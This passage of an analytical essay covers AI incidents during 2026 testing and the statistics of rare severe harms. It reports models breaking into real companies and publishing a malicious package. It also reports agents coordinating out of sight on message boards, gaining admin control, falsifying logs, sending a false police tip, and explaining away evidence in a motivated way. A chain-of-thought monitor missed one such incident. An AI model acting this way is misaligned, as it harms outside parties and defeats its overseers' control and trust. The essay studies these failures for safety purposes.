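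- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before the repository's own defences removed it. Claude then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- In one run, an experimental model could not reach its assigned target, broke into another company's application instead, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

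The prompts in all six runs told Claude that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other about how the environment worked.

More cases followed. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its cybersecurity tests. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page also lists OpenAI agents as involved in that case. CNN reported that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and The Indian Express reported that a Google model had broken into three (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

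The table gives the main dates, all in 2026, for the cases with the fullest public record.

| Case | Occurrence | Detection by the developer | Public disclosure | First corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July, after unauthorised internet access from 26 May | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July | Test blocked on 20 July; main model shut down by 25 July |
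| Three incidents with Claude models | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Cybersecurity tests stopped on 23 July |
| Fourth incident, with an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | Measures adopted after the July findings |
| False police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 | July | About two months later | October | Live internet access suspended for all internal evaluations in October |

### The warnings OpenAI had

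OpenAI had at least three chances to intervene before its agents reached Hugging Face. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant for installing software. By 26 May, some had used that service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw both kinds of activity around that time, 46 days before the attack began.

On 27 June, with 14 days to go, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the message board and moving through the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also mentions this decision.

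The third chance came on 5 July, six days before the attack, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed the software service. Responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline, rebuilt it without the weakness the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet by another route and had set up a new message board.

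According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The June responders had known about the board just over a week earlier, but the company failed to pass this on. Rebuilding the service fixed a real flaw and deleted the old messages, but it did not change the experimental model or address why agents kept looking for flaws. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access existed, and it later found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour.

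OpenAI also had a tool that might have prevented the break-in. It was already using AI monitors to read models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. But its own staff had seen agents online 46 days before the attack, and the company did not stop the tests in May or June.

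Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but did not know which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own model only on 20 July, when responders investigating a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them.

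The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting down the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Failures that nobody noticed

No alarm alerted Anthropic to its three incidents. The earliest happened in April, so it went unnoticed for roughly three months. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records all along, but the company had no particular reason to look for it until OpenAI disclosed a much more conspicuous failure.

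Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. In September the company explained that it had used AI agents to search the records quickly, and that the search had overlooked some transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently but had not yet produced any findings. The transcripts included a break-in from January, about seven months earlier, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been unable to abort its task.

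Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to read more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around data restrictions, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

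One of these milder failures shows why slow detection matters even when the harm is slight. During a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody noticed for two months, according to Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*. The police had marked the tip as spam, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). If detectives had taken it seriously, they could have spent those two months pursuing an innocent person, and Anthropic would not have known to warn them.

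### From misconfiguration to misalignment

In its first explanation, on 30 July, Anthropic stressed the faulty set-up. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude was following instructions to attack a target and had been wrongly told in its prompt that it was offline. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the experimental model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real.

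The British case soon made this explanation look incomplete, since the testers there had deliberately given Claude internet access. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its account: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September the company judged the behaviour misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

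Several experiments led to the change. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from different points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the outside systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking much as before unless the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, which suggests that the model had explained those signs away during the original run.

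Two other findings are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it sometimes expressed more confidence than it had.

In the experiments, researchers also reran the experimental model from points in its transcript, and it continued the attack most of the time. Its original decision to stop, the most encouraging part of the July account, may therefore have been luck, though it had looked like a sign that newer models behave better.

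Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions would probably have helped. Mythos 5, by contrast, carried on despite considerable evidence that should have stopped it.

Anthropic still thinks that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. This is compatible with the later diagnosis, because the break-ins depended on both the open connection and how the models used it. But a company that had settled for the first explanation could have closed the connection without changing the models' behaviour.

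Anthropic did not find a definitive cause of the biased reasoning. In August it suspected that training tasks which models can complete only by cheating had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, misbehaving more than Anthropic's public models did. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in the real incidents. Anthropic later found that biased reasoning had not become more common during training, which makes it less likely that the tasks were directly rewarding it. This lends some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that AI companies cannot trace a failure the way NASA traced the Apollo 1 fire.

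METR's agreement with Anthropic covered an initial eight weeks and gave METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published findings from that investigation by early December 2026.

### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

The explanation of the Hugging Face attack changed too. OpenAI (2026) first reported that the models were so intent on solving a test that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But the agents believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. If METR and Redwood are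 right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

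(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Anthropic similarly found that its own tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's limits. Both companies have since begun to look for broken tasks or to train models to stop safely when they encounter one.

METR and Redwood also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small falsifications. OpenAI replied in its own report that none of the attempts it had observed changed the logs its monitors see. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

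The three researchers who ran the independent investigation spent only six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of its employees' reasoning. This matters most for the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI has published that advice, but outsiders need the reasons for it to judge whether the new procedures would lead to a different decision.

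### Corrections and a second escape

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the experimental model on 25 July. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. In August it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

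The break-in was only one reason for these delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had already told the press that it would slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards. The pause shows that OpenAI would accept a costly delay, but it doesn't show that an incident alone would have persuaded the company to accept one.

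OpenAI also changed the default response to the most severe warnings. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call team had in effect needed a reason to stop the test, rather than a reason to let it continue.

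Less than a month after OpenAI set out these measures, another of its research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It now reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. The earlier corrections did not prevent a similar failure, but they may have helped, since the September failure was smaller than July's and the company responded by stopping work.

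Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests while it added a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with fewer safeguards must now check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may attack. The prompt should forbid internet access. In the old prompts, Claude was told only that it had no access, which gave it grounds to treat everything it could reach as part of the exercise.

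The company had worked on related problems before July. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than a tenth of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The company says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

The correction then spread slowly from one kind of test to another. By the end of August, Anthropic wanted cybersecurity tests to run offline by default. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company suspended live web access for all internal evaluations only after the October findings. The false police tip came from an ordinary test, a kind to which Anthropic had not yet applied the correction. The tip predates the August rules, so it doesn't show that they failed.

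It is harder to tell whether the models themselves have improved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how often they would take such actions against a real company. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reviews the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

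### What each view can claim

Supporters of trial and error can fairly say that the failures did limited damage and led two competing companies to delay valuable work. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records within two days, and companies usually take longer to learn from each other's failures. The incidents also revealed faults that Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed.

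But a small trial stays small only if someone monitors it. OpenAI restated its policy of limited, closely monitored use in the same week that it disclosed the break-in, yet its monitors of models' reasoning had not been running on the tests involved. In both July and September, another failure occurred before OpenAI had fully corrected the previous one. The company could keep learning because each failure did tolerable harm. The harm was tolerable partly because the agents were trying to do little more than get a passing score.

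These events count against the strictest form of the no-warning view, in which dangerous systems do nothing alarming until they are likely to win. OpenAI's agents acted early and left tens of thousands of messages behind. Kokotajlo's mutineers would have waited, but an agent that cares about today's test has no reason to wait, so the agents' behavior is weak evidence about a system with longer-term aims. The events give more support to the worry that people will misread precursors. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet more than six weeks before the attack, and Anthropic at first accepted a model's own account of what it believed. Developers who accept such accounts would be badly placed if a model had a reason to mislead them.

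Tests caused these failures, which is a problem for advocates of deliberate testing. Biologists had used weakened bacteria for their riskier recombinant DNA work, but the AI companies tested their models at close to full strength, with safeguards removed. Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on a single layer of containment. But the companies already had much of the missing signal. OpenAI's alerts in June and early July were the kind of near-miss report these advocates want, and they reached people who could have stopped the tests. Anthropic had held the transcript of the January break-in for about seven months before anyone read it for signs of trouble.

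## How severity is distributed and what a record without disaster can show

AI companies could learn from the break-ins of 2026 because the damage was limited. They can probably keep learning this way if the next failures are at most a few times worse. But a long run of mild incidents is much less reassuring if one failure could do more harm than all the earlier ones combined.

### Severity scores

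MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores the harm in each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and most scores are low. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). For direct financial harm, 1,166 (78%) scored 1 and ten (0.7%) scored 5. MIT reports that only one incident has ever scored above negligible for direct environmental damage.

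Serious incidents seem to be getting more common. MIT found that the number of incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Part of that rise is explained by growth in reports of all kinds, which were increasing by about half each year. MIT also found a sharp increase in 2024 in high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk, though many of those people may not have been harmed.

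Giudici and colleagues used versions of the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, to compare how concentrated each type of harm is. Their indices show how unevenly incidents are spread over five severity levels, so they are high when most incidents share a level, even if that level is "negligible". Environmental harm had the highest concentration, followed by damage to infrastructure and property. One of the two main indices would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same score, and environmental harm reaches 0.461 because almost all its scores are 1.

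Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity. They also calculated a simpler measure that rises as more incidents receive high scores. For direct harm, this measure ranks the ten categories in almost exactly the opposite order from the index, with malicious content first and environmental harm last.

Self-driving cars have a longer history of incidents, but their severity scores are no more informative. Of the 75 incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, 33 were rated negligible and 39 minor (together 96%), three substantial and none severe. These ratings describe impact on national security, because the data had no better measure of severity. The three substantial incidents were the navigation app Waze directing drivers towards wildfires, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the Cruise robotaxi that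 dragged a pedestrian. The fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018 were not among them, so they rank below the allegations about Tesla's software.

### Why scores cannot reveal the worst cases

A five-point scale ranks incidents by severity but does not measure how much worse one is than another. An incident that scores 4 could be twice as bad as one that scores 2, or a thousand times as bad. To add up severity, analysts have to choose a weight for each level, and they cannot determine the right weights from the data. Abraham and colleagues gave negligible incidents a weight of 1, minor ones 3 and substantial ones 10. With those weights, the three substantial incidents account for 17% of the total. If substantial incidents had a weight of 100 instead, the same three would account for 67%.

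The top level has no upper limit either. On an older scale in the AI Incident Database, the highest level, "critical", includes events in which "many humans were or were almost killed". A crash that kills thirty people and a pandemic that kills thirty million would both be critical.

Nuclear power has the same problem. The International Nuclear Event Scale stops at 7, the level given to both Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared the scale with the dollar cost of accidents and found that the two disasters would have to be rated 10 or 11 to match their cost.

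Incident databases that rely on news reports contain too large a share of serious incidents, because journalists are more likely to miss mild ones. The amount of coverage is also a poor measure of severity. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of news about AI risks, groups about 265,000 reports into 54,386 incidents. The average incident has 4.87 reports, but a small number have far more. That distribution reflects what attracts journalists, who may write more about a celebrity deepfake than about a fraud that ruins a hundred pensioners.

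Scoring errors matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. Spot checks have found errors in the tracker's severity scores. Only ten incidents are rated at the highest level for direct financial harm, so a handful of mistakes could change that number substantially. MIT advises treating patterns in the data as indicative and checking them by other means.

To estimate how bad the worst incidents could be, researchers need losses in a common unit, such as dollars or deaths, for many incidents of very different sizes. Insurance claims provide this in other fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that closed claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist, so it combines simulations with data on ordinary computer security incidents.

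### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, named after an economist who studied incomes. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is:

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^a

The tail index, a, determines how quickly large losses become rare. When a is 2.5, a loss ten times as large is about 316 times as rare (10^2.5), so very large losses add little to the total. When a is 1.1, a loss ten times as large is only about 13 times as rare, so the larger losses add nearly as much to the total as the smaller ones.

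As long as a is greater than 1, the worst fraction p of events carries this share of the total harm:

share = p^((a − 1) ÷ a)

The formula follows from two facts. A fraction p of events cause losses greater than m × p^(−1/a). Losses above any threshold average a ÷ (a − 1) times that threshold, so all losses average a ÷ (a − 1) times m. Dividing the harm from the worst fraction p of events by the total harm cancels m and a ÷ (a − 1), which leaves p × p^(−1/a), the formula above.

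| Tail index a | How much rarer a tenfold larger loss is | Share of harm from the worst 1% | Share from the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13 times | 66% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 22% | 10% |
| 2.0 | 100 times | 10% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 316 times | 6% | 2% |

Averages from short records are usually too low when the tail is heavy. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.1 and a smallest loss of $1 million, which gives a true average of $11 million. A record of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of including none of the worst 0.1% of events, which account for 53% of the harm. The expected average of a record without those events is about $5.1 million, less than half the true figure. The other 10% of records include at least one such event, and their averages are usually much too high. When a is 2.5, missing the worst 0.1% hardly matters, because those events account for less than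 2% of the harm.

So if AI harm is heavy-tailed, most people who calculate an average from the first few years of incidents will underestimate the danger, even if they record every incident correctly. They also can't tell from the average alone that it is too low.

### Nuclear accidents and cyber losses

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette studied 175 nuclear accident events and found that their costs had an extremely heavy tail, with an estimated tail index of 0.5 to 0.6 for events after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less has no finite average, and the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. Real losses must have some limit, which makes their average finite, but that average depends mostly on the limit, which nobody has measured.

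Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Both happened after 1985, so an analyst that year would have had no example of the kind of accident responsible for most of the eventual cost.

The study also found that the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island. The industry may have learned to limit ordinary accidents without learning to prevent extreme ones. This is a serious problem for the trial-and-error view, because a company's typical incidents could become less severe while most of the original danger remained. However, two disasters are little evidence for the exact shape of the tail of the distribution, and Chernobyl's reactor had a different design from those in most countries.

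Estimates from computer security are similar. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal identities lost in each data breach and found a tail index of about 0.7. For attacks on cryptocurrency systems, *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.33 and finds that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. If that exponent is a tail index like a, the worst 1% of attacks would account for about 32% of the losses. Some researchers quote a + 1 instead, and if the 1.33 follows that convention, the tail would be far heavier.

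The cryptocurrency estimate has other weaknesses. The analysis cites a p-value below 0.001 as support for the Pareto pattern, but in the usual version of the test, a value that low is evidence against the pattern. The analysis also excludes more than $70 billion in losses from collapses such as that of the exchange FTX, because emergency controls could not have stopped them. That is a good reason, but excluding the largest losses can still make the tail look lighter than it is.

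None of these figures transfers directly to AI. But AI agents already break into computers, so some of the harm they do may be distributed like cyber losses. Most AI incidents so far have been mild, but so were most nuclear accidents and data breaches, so the mild record is not a good reason to assume a light tail.

### The case that AI losses are growing

Trout and colleagues found in their insurance report that incidents had grown more slowly than use, but they also see "signs of thickening tails", meaning that extreme losses are becoming more likely. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it for one customer. By 2025 a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search feature had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits against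 AI companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that some could settle for millions or tens of millions each.

This sequence is suggestive, but the examples are hand-picked and some of the losses are only plaintiffs' claims. It also describes chatbots rather than AI as a whole, since an Uber self-driving car had already killed a pedestrian in 2018. The largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the distribution stays the same. With four times as many incidents and a tail index of 1.1, the largest loss would typically be about 3.5 times as big (4^(1/1.1)). That increase is much too small to explain a rise from one refund to tens of millions of dollars, so AI products are probably also being used where mistakes cost more.

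A stronger reason to expect large losses is that many businesses depend on the same few models. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to the insurance report. A defect in one of these models could cause thousands of small failures at once, which incident databases might record as thousands of mild events. An insurer can usually protect itself by selling many policies, because its customers rarely all have a bad year together. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that this protection fails when a shared model can harm all the customers at once, since selling more policies doesn't change the risk from a common failure.

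Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses "could become" heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control extreme risks, which is a fair reading of their evidence. A fivefold rise in average severity would cancel the 80% fall in incidents per use that the same report estimated, and with a heavy tail, a single event could raise the average that much.

### What a clean record rules out

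Even when a particular disaster has never happened, the number of chances it had to happen gives some information about how likely it is. Suppose a failure has probability p in each run of an AI system, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution to:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

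After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

None of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests involved anything as harmful as disabling a hospital's computers. With 95% confidence, the rate of such events is at most 3 ÷ 141,006, or about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, ten million similar runs would produce about 213 of them. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 141,006 runs are too few to show that. To lower the bound to one in a billion, Anthropic would need three billion runs without such an event.

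A bound of one in 47,000 may be good enough for a mild failure, but it is almost useless for a disaster a million times as harmful as a typical failure. If such a disaster happened once in 47,000 runs, it would on average do as much harm per run as about 21 typical failures.

The bound is also weaker than it looks, because runs of the same test are rarely independent. For example, four of the six runs in which Claude broke into real systems involved the same model and the same company. Suppose, with invented figures, that 141,000 runs consisted of 1,000 different tasks, each repeated 141 times, and that a task either always causes the disaster or never does. Repeating a task would then add no information, so the testers would effectively have 1,000 trials instead of 141,000, and the bound would rise to about one in 333. Real tests probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

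Missed events weaken the bound further. If reviewers would recognise only half the disasters in their records, 141,006 apparently clean runs provide about as much evidence as 70,503 runs with perfect detection, and the bound doubles to one in 23,500. Such misses are a realistic concern, since Anthropic's first search overlooked the January break-in. The bound also does not apply to a new model, or to the same model with new tools, because either change may alter the failure rate.

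Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

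Those figures describe an earlier stage of the industry. On the same round-the-clock schedule, the 3,067 cars in Waymo's school-bus recall would cover 275 million miles in about five months, and the 20,000 cars it reportedly plans would cover 8.8 billion in about two years. Ordinary use can supply evidence that test driving could not. But the company collects that evidence by exposing the public to the danger it is trying to measure, and each software update may change the death rate before the cars have driven enough miles to measure it.

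### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Chatbots are easier to study because researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used this to predict failures that had not yet appeared in their tests. They estimated the probability that a query would lead to a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

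They then looked at how the most dangerous query's probability of success grows with the number of queries. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 1,000 attempts (10^−3) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 100 (10^−2). Ten times as many queries reduces the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2. If the pattern continues, the exponent falls to 1.33 for 10,000 queries and 0.89 for 100,000. The worst of 10,000 queries would then succeed about 5% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%, although the developer has tested only 1,000.

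The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in each test and extended it.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, although such answers may not predict what a model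 would do with real tools.

A factor of ten is a large error for a decision about release, but these forecasts can still be more useful than a test that finds no harmful answers. If 900 queries produce none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 300 on the rate of harmful answers, whether or not any query came close to producing one. The method of Jones and colleagues can distinguish these two cases.

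Later work has reduced the number of answers needed to measure the underlying probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled answers from a deliberately less safe version of a model, then corrected for how much less likely the original model was to give them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and the method could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Five hundred harmless answers from the original model would show only that its rate of harmful answers was probably below one in 167.

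Their results also show that a single safe answer is weak evidence of safety. When they put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

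The probability of the rarest failures remains hard to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested estimation methods on small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero, while others tended to overestimate. The best choice depended on how harmful each kind of error would be, and a tester worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

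OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often a model will misbehave with its behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an older model, had a newer one write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate after release. They drew on about 1.3 million conversations in all. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 84% of the time.

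OpenAI's least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a harmless-sounding fault: the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model, partly because many rates had barely changed.

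This method can also miss very rare failures. OpenAI set its detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one case in 33,000. A failure just below that threshold could occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Jones and colleagues predicted at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and they assumed that the kind of query would stay the same. But users change their behaviour when a new model can do more, and attackers adapt to whatever it refuses. The researchers must also decide in advance which behaviour to measure, so they cannot use the method to predict a failure nobody has thought of. The method does not predict severity either. A developer who knows how often a model will explain how to make a poison still does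 not know how many people will use the explanation, or how many they will hurt.

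## Whether small failures share their causes with disasters

Studying mild failures may show how a disaster would happen, even though counting them is a poor way to estimate how often disasters will happen. If a near miss and a disaster have the same causes, engineers who remove those causes after the near miss also prevent the disaster. Safety researchers call the assumption of shared causes the common-cause hypothesis. Near-miss reporting is of little use unless this hypothesis is true, according to *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), a doctoral thesis that tested it on one British railway company.

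### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, proposed in 1931 that minor and serious accidents share causes. He analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for each one that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none, according to Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018). Safety managers draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many of them inferred that a company could prevent deaths by reducing the small accidents at the bottom.

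Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. The safety writer Fred Manuele says in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why, and that his original files no longer exist. Even an accurate ratio would not establish that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. For example, a town might have 300 kitchen burns for every death by drowning, but making stoves safer would not prevent drownings.

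The triangle is least reliable when people apply it across different hazards. A former safety director at General Motors told Safety+Health that in the late 1980s the dangers killing the company's workers were unrelated to the sprains and strains in its injury reports. Senior managers resisted this conclusion because they believed in the triangle. Across the United States, recordable injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*. This comparison is rough because it compares a rate with a count that grows with the workforce.

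Yorio and Moore ran a much larger test, on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Each additional near miss at a mine was associated with 8% higher odds of a death there the following year. But large mines have more accidents of every kind, and when they controlled for hours worked and other injuries, the figure dropped to 2%. With each permanently disabling injury, the odds of a death were 6.6 times as high before these adjustments and 1.37 times as high after them. Milder injuries, including those that made workers miss days of work, no longer predicted deaths.

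The near misses may have kept some predictive value because the events American mines have to report include gas explosions, roof falls and hoist failures, any of which could easily kill someone. Even so, a badly run mine could have more near misses and more deaths without the same faults causing both.

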